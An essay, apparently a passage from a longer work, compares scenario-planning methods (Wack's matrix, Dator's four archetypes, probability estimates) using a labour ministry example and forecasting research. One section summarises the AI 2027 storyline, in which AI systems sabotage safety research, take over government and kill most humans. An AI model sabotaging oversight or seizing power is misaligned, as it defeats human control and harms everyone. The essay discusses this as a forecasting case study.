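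Even the modest version is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the two-by-two matrix. Wack rejected his French matrix, and the scenarios that made him famous came from studying particular governments. Thomas Chermack, in *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, points out that no surviving notes explain how Wack chose the two axes, and that his other well-known matrix only sorted oil exporters into groups. The eight stages therefore look more like the exercise he abandoned than the work he was proud of. Futurescreening (2015), summarising an article about Wack by Chermack and Laura Coons, repeats a warning against consultants who sell a group exercise as the whole job, since a two-day workshop can't replace deep thinking.

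### The objection to good and bad labels

People who build scenarios from driving forces dislike best and worst cases for two reasons. The first is that the labels hide causes. Wack dismissed most scenarios of his day because they only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. Managers already know that the price could be high or low, but they need to know what would push it up or down. Chermack likewise complains that firms that say they do scenario planning have often written only a best case, a worst case and a continuation of the status quo.

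Second, the labels make it easy to choose a favourite scenario before thinking about what would bring it about. Wack described Shell in the early 1970s as "having an affair with expansion". If he had given its executives a future called "optimistic" in which oil stayed plentiful, they would have had a respectable reason to keep ordering tankers.

But Wack's own work suggests a partial defence of optimistic scenarios. The three-miracles story was optimistic, and it changed minds because the team listed everything that had to go right and then checked how likely each was. A writer told to be optimistic can do the same. The objection seems right about the title of a finished scenario but weaker about the instruction to its writer. The ministry could still ask a team for a pessimistic story, then call it "Two suppliers" before showing it to anyone. Wack regretted that the 1972 scenarios had no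 names to convey what drove each one.

The matrix has the same problem. If each axis has a better end and a worse end, one corner combines the two better ends and another combines the two worse ones. In the ministry's matrix, the lower right corner is plainly the bad one. Chermack warns that axes with yes-or-no ends easily produce good, bad and status quo scenarios, and he advises describing each end with three or four phrases so that the two ends differ in kind.

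In an example from his book, this helps with only one of the two axes. A fish and wildlife agency crossed the type of habitat, urban or wild, with public attitudes to wildlife. Neither habitat is obviously better, and each calls for different work. But the attitudes ran from "mutualist", which roughly means treating animals as fellow creatures, to "divisive", and few agencies would hope for division. Some uncertainties, such as the number of deaths from coronavirus, have a bad end however a group words the axis.

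A more serious problem is that the matrix leaves out most of the possible combinations. Suppose the ministry had found ten clusters with two outcomes each. These can combine in 1,024 ways, but the matrix shows only four corners. Each corner fixes two clusters and leaves eight open, so a writer could complete it in 256 ways. If she chooses outcomes because they suit the corner, she lets mood shape the scenario, which the method was meant to prevent. Morphological analysis considers more of the combinations, because it lists the values of every driving force and examines how they combine.

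The catastrophe of January 2043, when a faulty update brought down the power grid, is one future missing from the ministry's matrix, because neither axis concerns the grid. The matrix might never include it, since stage 5 favours clusters that are both important and uncertain, and a group that feels fairly sure the power will stay on will rank that cluster low. Requiring a catastrophe scenario makes someone look for such a failure anyway.

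### Dator's four archetypes

Dator (2009) recounts in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* that he began his career expecting to predict the future from good data. He soon met many confident predictions that contradicted one another, each convincing to anyone who accepted its premises, so he started to collect them. He looked at corporate plans, politicians' statements, laws, opinion polls, science fiction and the last chapters of books, where authors like to speculate. He decided that nearly all of these images of the future fell into four groups. The exceptions were images in which little changes, and the belief that the future is unknowable and in God's hands.

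To apply the archetypes, a planner assumes each pattern in turn and uses what is known about the subject's history and present state to work out what the subject would look like under that pattern. Dator calls this deductive forecasting. The last column below shows how it might work for the ministry.

| Archetype | Pattern | Paid work in the ministry's country |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The economy keeps growing, as nearly every government and company officially expects. | New trades appear as fast as software closes old ones. |
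| Collapse | Society, or some part of it, falls to a lower level of development or ends altogether. | Payments and power fail, and many people return to farm work and barter. |
| Discipline | People restrain growth because resources are running out or because they value something else more. | Customers, unions and churches keep teaching and care for human beings, and people share the remaining work in shorter weeks. |
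| Transformation | Technology changes human life beyond recognition. | Machines do nearly everything, and a job is a rare hobby. |

The transformation row contains the future that the ministry missed. One of the scenarios Dator gave to students at the International Space University in Strasbourg is a version of it, in which artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work.

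The discipline archetype is the most useful addition, because neither the moods nor the matrix produced a scenario in which a country could automate more but chooses not to. Many disciplined societies would depend on strict laws, though, and the ministry's scenarios must leave the law as it is. In the table's version, the restraint therefore comes from customers, unions and churches.

Dator has a good argument for fixing the patterns in advance. When he asks people about the future, most describe the present, continued and perhaps amplified. If times are good, they see no need to plan for bad ones, and if terrorism is in the news, they expect a future full of terrorism. A group told to be optimistic or pessimistic may similarly describe this year's hopes and fears. Asking the group to imagine a fixed pattern, such as a disciplined society, moves its thinking further from current events.

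But the archetypes came from futures that people had already imagined, so a future nobody has thought of has no category of its own. The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain. On his blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines keeps growth, collapse and transformation but replaces discipline with "new equilibrium", in which a system under threat gives up something to save itself. His example is the rescue of the banks at the start of the Great Recession. He thinks Dator's disciplined society sounds more like a transformation. If two experienced futurists can sort the same story differently, the four categories are a convenient way to group scenarios rather than a finding about the future.

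### No best case and no worst case

Dator writes that each archetype has good and bad features, that none is good or bad "per se", and that there is "no such thing" as a best or worst case. He argues that some people would welcome a simpler life and the end of the economic rat race. He also argues that every disaster has winners as well as losers, and that lawyers, doctors, firefighters and soldiers already make a good living from other people's misfortunes. He thinks people should learn to live well in whatever future they get.

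He also cites his workshops as evidence. Each group enters one future without having seen the others, ideally in a room with matching furniture, sounds and actors. At an August 2006 meeting about Hawaii in 2050, more than 500 people each spent 45 minutes in one such room and then 45 in another. At the end of a workshop, if most groups found a way to cope, the organiser points this out and says it helps to show there is no worst case.

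That proves little, because in his sample instructions he tells the groups to cope. He asks participants not to argue about whether the future is likely, to respond positively, and to accept that "It just doesn't get any better than this!" People who follow those instructions for an hour show that they can imagine coping, which is useful, but someone living through a famine might not cope.

Dator's definition of collapse also includes the extinction of all humans, which has no winners and seems to be a worst case if anything is. The claim works better as advice about running a discussion. For most of his career, clients did not want to consider collapse at all, and many futurists left it out to please them. Presenting it as a place where people live and work may be the only way to get clients to look at it. Dator still asks participants for value judgements, but only after they have explored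 their future. They then discuss how close it comes to the one they would prefer, which five things would help to bring about its desirable aspects, and which five would prevent the undesirable ones.

### Wood in 2050

In a joint project, the US Forest Service and Dator's research centre applied the archetypes to a technology, materials made from wood particles measured in billionths of a metre (Bengston, Dator and colleagues, 2016, *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials*). These materials are light, strong and renewable, and researchers hope to use them in car parts, compostable electronics and paint-on solar panels. Some cellulose fibres of this size may also damage DNA or inflame the lungs, although most of the safety studies had used cotton instead of wood.

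The team of four began with a theory of why societies change, in which technology is a leading cause. They traced the driving forces behind American forestry, read what others had written about its future, and searched for new developments that might interrupt current trends. Then they gave each driving force a different value in each archetype. The method is closer to intuitive logics than it first appears, because both use driving forces. But the archetypes determine the combinations in advance, while in intuitive logics the group chooses two forces and combines their extremes.

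In the growth scenario, the wood material falls below $3 a pound in 2025 and gradually replaces materials made from petroleum. Plantations of genetically modified trees spread in the 2030s. The economy thrives, but climate change reaches the high end of past projections, extinctions accelerate and wildfires burn more land each year.

The collapse scenario is subtitled "New Beginning". The federal government fails, people burn wood because oil is scarce, and most of the forests disappear. Activists attack the Forest Service's nanotechnology laboratories, and the agency runs out of money. A volunteer group called the Community-Based Foresters Guild protects the remaining forest from fire, poachers and bandits, while engineered animals and bacteria from the old laboratories are still loose and breeding.

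In the discipline scenario, the United States becomes a collection of city-states that make what they need from local wood, and forests recover. Forestry is part science and part religion, and district rangers enforce social and environmental rules, with harsh punishments for offenders. In the transformation scenario, nanotechnology exceeds even its inventors' greatest hopes, energy is free, and humans share an artificial world spanning the Earth, the Moon and Mars with several kinds of successor.

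A cheap material that people can make from local trees and print into any shape supplies a global consumer economy in one story and strict, self-sufficient towns in another. The technology can therefore succeed completely without determining how people will live, a point that an optimistic and a pessimistic account of the same material could easily leave out. The growth story is also a poor match for "optimistic", since its forests burn while those of the disciplined society recover.

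The team required a research paper or other evidence behind every detail. This is a higher standard than the moods alone require, but the sources include a survival manual, James Wesley Rawles's *How to Survive the End of the World as We Know It*, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Such books show that somebody takes an idea seriously, which is weaker than showing it could happen. The practical advice is sensible, particularly to study health effects early and discuss the technology openly with the public. But it is based largely on the public opposition to genetically modified crops, and it isn't clear that the team needed four futures to reach it. The team completed eight of the method's sixteen steps and stopped before choosing a preferred future and a plan, so we can't tell from this project whether the scenarios led to better decisions.

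### Must a collapse be catastrophic?

A system can collapse without causing a catastrophe, which depends on what people lose. A company, a village or a government agency can collapse while nearly everyone it served finds a replacement. Dator notes that communities and organisations vanish every day. Hines uses "collapse" even more mildly, for a system that has become dysfunctional, such as an economy where stagnation has become normal. For the ministry, that would be a pessimistic scenario, not a catastrophic one.

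The Forest Service story is catastrophic despite its hopeful subtitle. In it, the world's population has fallen sharply and species have been permanently lost. Some survivors find a purpose in guarding the last forests, but that doesn't reduce the loss. A planner who files the story under "New Beginning" could overlook that preparing for it would mostly mean keeping people alive.

Catastrophes can also happen without a collapse. In the Millennium Project's dark scenario, the world economy carries on after the bioterrorist attack of 2035. In the growth scenario for forestry, the economy booms throughout, but the accelerating extinctions are permanent. People who build scenarios only from Dator's archetypes would still need to check each one for losses of this size. If they used only the four framings instead, they would need to ask which institutions survive the catastrophe, because rebuilding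 is far easier with a working government.

Dator also claims that in the long run all four archetypes "have equal probabilities of happening". He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can accurately predict anything but the narrowest and nearest futures. He collected images of the future, which show what people imagine, and even among these, continued growth was by far the most common. His advice to consider all four with equal seriousness does not depend on the claim, because a ministry might sensibly spend a day on a future it gives a one-in-twenty chance if that future would ruin the country.

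## The case for attaching probabilities to scenarios

Dator had no evidence for giving his four archetypes equal probabilities, but forecasters would say he was right to want numbers. They argue that a decision-maker who won't say how likely the scenarios are will still weight them without noticing. For example, a minister may give the catastrophe more weight because it was the best written and she remembers it best, and she will give no weight to a future that nobody wrote down.

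The labour ministry's scores show how much can depend on these weights. Suppose two officials accept every score in the ministry's original table but disagree about how probable each scenario is. To get a policy's expected score, each official multiplies its score in each of the four scenarios by the probability they assign to that scenario, then adds the results.

| Chances of the optimistic, pragmatic, pessimistic and catastrophic scenarios | Fast adoption | Adoption with oversight | Restriction |
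|---|---|---|---|
| First official: 40%, 45%, 14%, 1% | 65.8 | 63.6 | 37.4 |
| Second official: 20%, 50%, 25%, 5% | 53.0 | 57.8 | 40.5 |
| Equal chances: 25% each | 42.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 |

The first official would choose fast adoption and the second would choose oversight, even though they agree completely about what each policy would do in each future. If neither states any odds, they will probably spend the meeting arguing about inspectors and subsidies. The last row shows a planner who declines to choose among the four futures and weights them equally. This gives the collapse of the power grid a one-in-four chance, which he might not defend if asked.

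Using probabilities also limits the effect of raising restriction's catastrophic score to 95, as one official wanted. That change reversed the ministry's decision when it compared regrets. With expected scores, even if we start from the second official's gloomier odds and keep the relative odds of the other three futures the same, the catastrophe would need a chance of about 22 per cent before restriction scored highest.

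The forecasters overstate their case a little. A ministry that picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret isn't using probabilities, even implicitly. But it usually knows something about how likely each scenario is, and this rule ignores that knowledge.

Each probability has to cover a range of futures that resemble the story, because the exact story, down to the old switchgear at the port, has almost no chance of coming true. If the four probabilities add up to 100 per cent, futures unlike any of the stories get no probability, such as the one with cheap, reliable software and hardly any jobs.

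### Why a fuller story seems likelier

Adding causes and details to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction rule and showed that people often break it, including professional forecasters.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as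 high. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.)

The analysts made the same mistake about oil. They put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American consumption at 0.22 per cent, but the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 per cent. In a similar test, half of a group of 245 Canadian students put the chance of a flood drowning more than a thousand people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent. The other half put the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1 per cent.

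The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the statements and so had nothing to contrast it with. This is a good answer to the objection that people read the shorter statement as "they suspend relations without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman think the mistake comes from the causal link. If Russia had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been fairly likely, and people seem to start from that higher probability when they judge the chance of both events. In their experiments on criminal motives, a cause raised the estimate most when it was believable but people hadn't already thought of it. This is a problem for scenario writers, because a good scenario supplies exactly that kind of cause. The ministry sent back every turn of events that had no cause, which made its stories more instructive but probably also made them seem more likely than they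 were.

The researchers designed their questions to produce the error, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary planning. They also found a way to reduce it. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When other students considered 100 men and first estimated how many were over 55, only 11 per cent made the mistake. A ministry could use the same method by asking its panel to imagine 100 countries like its own and estimate how many lose their power grid by 2050, and how many of those lose it to a faulty update. The method may not work as well for unique events as for heart attacks.

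The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *21 Expert Political judgment*, the project ran for almost twenty years, and experts rated three possible outcomes of each event from 0 to 10, with the ratings meant to add up to 10. For example, they might consider whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

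Tetlock found that scenario exercises inflated the experts' probabilities. Imagining how an outcome could come about made it seem likelier, and this could happen for several mutually exclusive outcomes at once. Suppose an expert gives the three possible results of an election probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. She then writes a story for each, finds all three more believable, and raises her probabilities to 60%, 50% and 40%. They now add up to 150%, so we know before the election that she has made a mistake, which a planner who never asked for numbers would miss.

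Stating probabilities also lets people measure how well they learn. Tetlock divided his experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who explain most things with one. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprising result, foxes adjusted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. In some exercises, hedgehogs adjusted their beliefs in the wrong direction.

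### Ten likely steps and five unlikely routes

The probability of a whole story is the probability of the first step, multiplied by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The story will probably not happen, which may surprise a reader who found every step plausible.

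Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives a result that is very sensitive to the estimates. Ten steps at 90 per cent each leave a 35 per cent chance, and ten at 95 per cent leave 60 per cent. Critics can also misuse the calculation by splitting a scenario into more and more steps. With perfect estimates, the extra steps would not change the result, because they would be nearly certain once the earlier ones had happened. But most people hesitate to write 99 per cent, so a critic who asks for enough separate estimates can make almost any future look very unlikely.

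The arithmetic gives the probability of one particular story, but its ending may be much more likely because other stories can lead to it too. Suppose the ministry's engineers think of five ways the country could lose its power grid: a faulty update, a foreign attack, a solar storm, a war next door, or a flood that destroys the spare transformers. They give each a 5 per cent chance of being the first to bring the grid down. Only one can be first, so the chances add up to a 25 per cent chance of losing the grid. If each cause instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening at some point, the total would be about 23 per cent, because more than one could happen and simple addition would count those cases more than once.

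Tversky and Kahneman identified a separate reason why scenarios can mislead people about odds. People who judge by telling stories will overrate the chance that a careful plan succeeds, because success follows a sequence of likely steps, and underrate the chance that it fails, because failure can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is possible and setting limits on its probability.

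The ministry therefore most needs the probabilities of the endings. It would be mistaken to prepare only for the faulty update because that story was vivid, or to stop worrying about the grid because the story was far-fetched. The engineers still need stories to find the five routes.

### The planners' reply

Scenario planners who refuse to use probabilities think that numbers mislead when nobody knows much about the future, because a figure looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. They also think that once one scenario has the highest number, people stop thinking about the others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of this argument about AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners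 plan for contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would demand preparation, without waiting for everybody to agree on the odds of a war over Taiwan.

The survey results they cite give planners good reason for suspicion. When researchers asked AI experts when machines would outperform humans at every task, the median answer was 2047, but when they asked in the same survey about the full automation of labour, it was 2116. The second definition requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. Even with a single definition, changing the framing of the question could move the answer by ten to fifteen years, so a ministry that treated either date as fact would be relying partly on the wording of a questionnaire.

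Sarma and colleagues also point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. This seems right, but it is an argument for better forecasts. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment policy, and combining forecasts with scenario planning.

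Planners also find it hard to avoid probabilities entirely. A government can't prepare for every plausible disaster, so it has to rank them. Planning for a terrorist attack makes much more sense if the chance of it is one in fifty than if it is one in a billion. Planners who leave a one-in-a-billion disaster off their list have roughly judged its probability, even if they call it something else.

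Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and concluded that planners should stop treating them as alternatives. They propose a wider range of combinations, though their paper is conceptual and they describe its findings as tentative. One combination that might suit the ministry is to write its four stories without probabilities, then ask forecasters how likely each signpost is, such as two suppliers holding most of the software market by 2034. The ministry could then check the forecasts against events well before 2050.

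Another way to combine probabilities with scenarios is to estimate the chances of broad outcomes first and write the stories afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute took the first step in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Its panel estimated the chances that AI would reach various levels of impact by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, as a "technology of the decade", and the rise of humans is at level 10. The panel first answered in mid-2025 and expected a larger impact when it answered again in spring 2026. The levels measure how much AI changes society, not whether the change is good, so a planner would still need an optimistic and a pessimistic story for each of the higher levels.

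### Two storylines about AI

Detailed stories about AI are a good test of this dispute because some of their dates have already passed. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later joined and then left OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a storyline, meaning a single detailed and dated scenario. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he anticipated widespread chatbots, models that write out their reasoning in steps, and the benefits of giving a model more computing time for each answer. His fears about AI propaganda have held up less well.

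This is an impressive record, but one story is a small sample, and people remember it partly because it did well. To judge how much skill it took, we would also need to know what other well-informed people expected in 2021.

Kokotajlo's next storyline, *AI 2027*, was much more elaborate. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that their goal was predictive accuracy, and accepted that being concrete meant describing only one of many possible futures. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has nearly automated its programming by early 2027, and China steals its model. AI systems then speed up the research that improves them. Within about a year they reach superintelligence, which means being much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The company finds signs that its systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them safe, and a committee of officials and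 company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on as before. Its AI systems take over government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to share human aims, although nobody had time to make sure of it.

Eli Lifland and his coauthors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The second ending therefore began much as an optimistic scenario does, with the outcome chosen in advance. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that they tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed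 realistic. Writing an optimistic scenario can evidently show a writer, among other things, how much luck a good outcome would need.

Lifland acknowledged that adding detail made the scenario less likely. The team tried to choose the most likely course for the most important matters, such as when the takeoff would happen and how governments would respond, then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AI systems adopt. If two more details were each that likely, given the earlier ones, the chance of all three would be between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent.

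But he also believes that once people have handed everything to systems with other goals, disaster is "overdetermined", so the biological weapon is only one way for the story to end. As with the five routes to a power cut, a critic who shows that the weapon wouldn't work has ruled out only one route. It would be more effective to dispute that the systems would acquire such goals or that people would put them in charge, since every route depends on both.

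Choosing the most likely event at each point also makes a scenario too calm, as Lifland noticed. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will leave it out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in the thirty months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60 per cent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more wild events, but he knew that each one would have given critics something to mock.

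The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. In November 2025 they added a note explaining this. Many readers had presumably kept the number without its qualifications, as Revelle's colleagues did with the 1935 population report. Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to a later date before publication. According to AXRP, shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work, so the authors made few changes. A forecaster can revise a number in a minute, a practical advantage that the debate about principles tends to overlook.

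### The authors grade their own story

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the first months of its AI 2027 story with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

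| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

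The 65 per cent depends on several choices. One was to group the predictions by subject and average the groups, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Without this grouping, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. Another was which version of the forecast to use for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace forecast in one version, and at 66 per cent of the pace in the published version, whose graph contained an error.

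One of the lowest grades AI Futures Project gave its own predictions was for how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. In a reply to a reader, it said this arguably made the grading too harsh. It also published a spreadsheet so that others could combine the results differently.

By August the figure had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent for his own forecasts. But the update dropped the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so the new range doesn't measure quite the same thing as the earlier figure. The update also recorded some clear misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects in 2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but as far as the project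 could tell, this had not happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would become in a survey of public opinion.

Outsiders have judged the scenario both more generously and more harshly. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found it about one month behind, with essentially every prediction for August 2025 borne out by the end of September. This is hard to reconcile with the programming test, where the best score was still only 81 per cent at the end of the year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of an article in *The Guardian*. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that the inertia of the real world will delay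 any complete change in society.

Grading the early months can't settle Murray's objection. A score of 65 or 75 per cent measures how fast the world is moving along the story's path, assuming it is on that path. People can also agree on the early predictions while disagreeing about the ending. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone may expect human-level AI to take a long time either because they expect slow progress on tests or because they think the tests reveal little about how close it is. Someone with the second view could predict every score in 2025 correctly and still reject everything the story says about 2027. The authors' grading can therefore show that their claims were checkable and how fast events have followed them so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about either ending.

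The authors' forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In January 2026, according to Antena 3, they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to a new estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the story. All the authors now thought that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

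Forecasters can fairly say that this is how odds should behave when important evidence arrives. A planner could reply that a ministry that had planned around the January dates would have had to start again in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less convinced by the new forecast. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. He advised against plans that need superintelligence to arrive after 2027 and against plans with no fallback if it takes longer, which would suit either side of the dispute.

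## Do best-case and worst-case scenarios improve judgement?

Mowshowitz's advice to plan for both an early and a late superintelligence requires people to keep two opposite futures in mind and take each seriously. Planners hope that a best case and a worst case will help with this. People usually give too narrow a range when they estimate something uncertain, and two extreme stories might remind them how far things could go in either direction. Researchers have tested this idea, mostly by giving students small, short-term tasks. The results are discouraging for forecasts and somewhat better for decisions.

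### Forecasting the demand for phones

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) ran the experiment closest to the four framings in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*. Sixty-eight business students on a forecasting course saw graphs of twenty weeks' demand for six mobile phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that the true figure would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and decided how many units to make, with a combined limit of 750 for all six products.

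Twenty-three students saw only the graphs. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic paragraph about each product, and the remaining 22 read a strongly worded pair. For one phone, the optimistic paragraph described good reviews and a fair price, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of an essential part. The researchers had made demand in the graphs vary randomly around 125 units with no trend, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. They could also use each student's stated confidence to work out how much variation the student assumed.

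| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the forecasts (units) | 16.88 | 24.27 | 23.37 |
| Variation assumed for the steadier products (true figure 12.5) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Variation assumed for the more erratic products (true figure 25) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected sales from the production plan (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Students with scenarios made errors about 40 per cent larger than students without them. Forecasting software that used only the graphs had an average error of 10.67. The scenarios didn't eliminate overconfidence either, since all three groups assumed far too little variation, and hardly any more for the erratic products than for the steady ones.

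People who extend a graph by eye tend to give too much weight to the latest point. Goodwin and colleagues think the scenarios made this worse. When demand had just risen above average, the optimistic scenario seemed to fit and students discounted the pessimistic one, and they did the reverse when demand had just fallen below average. For example, demand for one phone was 99 units in the last week, well below its average of about 122. Entering those figures in the researchers' statistical model gives a forecast of about 99 without scenarios and about 92 with them.

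Some of the extra error may come from the experiment's use of a fixed right answer. A student who lowered her forecast after reading about a supplier dispute was being fairly sensible, but the right answer stayed at 125 whatever the stories said. This doesn't explain why forecasts made with scenarios moved further in whichever direction the graph had last moved, since every student given scenarios read one story of each kind. The researchers inferred from this pattern that students had ignored one of the stories, but they did not observe it directly.

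The students who were given scenarios noticed no harm from them. They rated the scenarios 4.38 and 4.25 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, so feedback forms are weak evidence that a scenario workshop has improved participants' forecasts.

### How the opposite story changes a forecast

In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments on product demand and a stock market index. People who had seen both a best-case and a worst-case scenario gave higher forecasts for the best case and lower ones for the worst than people who had seen only one, and they were more confident in those forecasts. The opposite scenario shouldn't affect a forecast, because it describes a different future. For example, an estimate of how many phones a company will sell if the reviews are good shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster has also read about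 a supplier dispute in the worst case.

This matters for tables like the labour ministry's, in which pay in 2050 is 150 in the optimistic scenario and 85 in the pessimistic one. If one person had filled in both columns, some of the gap might have come from comparing them. A wider gap could be an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the contrast may not widen it by the right amount, and the extra confidence doesn't help.

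*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) describes a later study by the same research group. Each of 118 people received graphs, computer forecasts and either only optimistic or only pessimistic scenarios for 18 products. They then formed 59 pairs, with one person from each group, and had to agree on a forecast. When people worked alone, their forecasts were affected by whether the scenarios were optimistic or pessimistic and by how strongly they were worded. In the pairs, the effect of strong wording on one side depended on how strong the wording was on the other. A committee's conclusion may therefore depend partly on which scenario is worded more forcefully. The ministry made its four stories the same length, and it should probably give them the same tone as well.

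The presentation also lists reduced overconfidence as a finding of the phone experiment, but the figures in the published article, which are more reliable, show no such reduction.

### Worst cases for essays and tax returns

The phone students had no personal interest in how many phones the company sold. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) studied people predicting their own work. In the first of its five experiments, students chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish it. They estimated when they would finish if the account came true, then when they really expected to finish. The researchers telephoned after the deadline to ask what had happened. The results below cover 78 students, though the researchers could not get finishing times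 for three of them.

| | Best case | Realistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, as outside raters judged it (1 to 10) | 8.47 | 7.36 | 2.65 |
| Problems in the story, on average | 0.13 | 0.48 | 5.85 |
| Plausibility, as the writer judged it (0 to 10) | 7.38 | 8.63 | 4.22 |
| Days before the deadline if the story came true | 2.37 | 1.43 | −0.74 |
| Days before the deadline the writer really expected | 1.51 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
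| Actual days before the deadline | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Students who had just written worst-case scenarios, in which their computers crashed and their work disappeared, still expected to finish more than a day before the deadline, much like the other students. No one in the experiment expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth did. Outside raters also found the worst-case scenarios less plausible than the others, so the students' doubts about them were not just self-deception. Predictions based on the worst cases were too pessimistic by about as much as predictions based on the best cases were too optimistic.

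Perhaps people asked for a "worst case" write stories too extreme to believe. In the second experiment, 107 students wrote three accounts in a row, each different from the ones before, without being told to be pessimistic. The later accounts contained more problems, though far fewer than the earlier worst cases. Students still based their final predictions on the first account, which was usually the most hopeful, although the third would have given more accurate predictions.

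The third experiment tested whether the order mattered. Students who wrote the best case first expected to finish 1.95 days early, those who wrote the worst case first expected to finish 1.17 days early, and a control group that wrote nothing expected to finish 2.01 days early. Individual predictions varied so much that the lower figure for the group that began with the worst case could easily have been due to chance. This suggests that writing a worst case has no large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

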